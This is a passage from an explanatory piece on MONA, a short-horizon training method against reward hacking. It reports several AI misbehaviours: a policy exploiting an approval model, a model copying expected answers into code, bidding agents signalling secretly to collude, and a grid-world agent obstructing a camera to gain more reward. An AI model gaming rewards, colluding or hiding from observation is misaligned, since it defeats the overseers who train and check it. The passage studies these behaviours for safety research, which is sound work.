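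Nobody could rate every step of millions of simulated drives, so the developers would have to train a model to imitate the approver's ratings, and the policy might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In a programming task, for example, a model could copy the expected answers into its code. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for an approver to judge.

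How well the method would work against collusion is also uncertain. The researchers built a series of auctions in which two models could have gained by taking turns to win cheaply. During ordinary training, the models tried several ways to coordinate, including using the size of their opening bids to secretly signal how much they could pay. But they never settled on one, and ended up bidding competitively, as they did under MONA. The experiment therefore could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. Calvano's pricing programs give some indirect support for the method, because they earned little above the competitive profit when they gave future profit a low weight.

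### The cost of excluding move 37

A rule that rewards only steps people can follow would probably have kept AlphaGo from learning move 37. Suppose, for illustration, that a panel of professionals gives the customary move an approval score of 0.6 and move 37 a score of 0.2. Neither move brings an immediate reward, so MONA would reward the customary one more, even if move 37 would win more games. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

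The method does not limit a system to copying people. The researchers prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the system will do at least as well as the expert, because it can always choose the best-rated action while the expert sometimes chooses a worse one. If the approval correctly measured the results of perfect play, the system would play perfectly. But Go professionals can't supply such ratings, and taking them from the results of self-play would bring back the outcomes that MONA excludes.

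Whether the cost is worth paying depends on what else ordinary training might find. Suppose that a share *p* of the strategies people cannot follow are real improvements worth *G* each, and the rest exploit a fault in the reward and do harm *H*. Excluding them all is better when

(1 − p) × H > p × G

If a real improvement brings 1 unit of benefit and a harmful strategy does 20 units of damage, it is better to exclude the strategies that behaviour leaves in doubt unless more than about 95% of them are real improvements. In Go, a bad strategy does almost no damage, so excluding the doubtful ones would only make the program weaker. On a public road, the damage includes injuries, and nobody knows what share of the doubtful strategies are real improvements.

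Developers can also choose a horizon between the two extremes, so that training counts rewards a few steps ahead. The researchers tried this in a small grid world, where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole but could get more reward by obstructing a camera and pushing in two. A longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to obstruct the camera. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

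Short-horizon training also does not guarantee that a system won't plan ahead. It removes one incentive to plan, but the system may already have learned to, or may learn to because planning helps it choose the next step. Leela's policy network learned to look ahead even though it only has to propose the next move. An overseer who relies on MONA would therefore still benefit from using activation patching to check whether information about later steps is affecting the system's choices.
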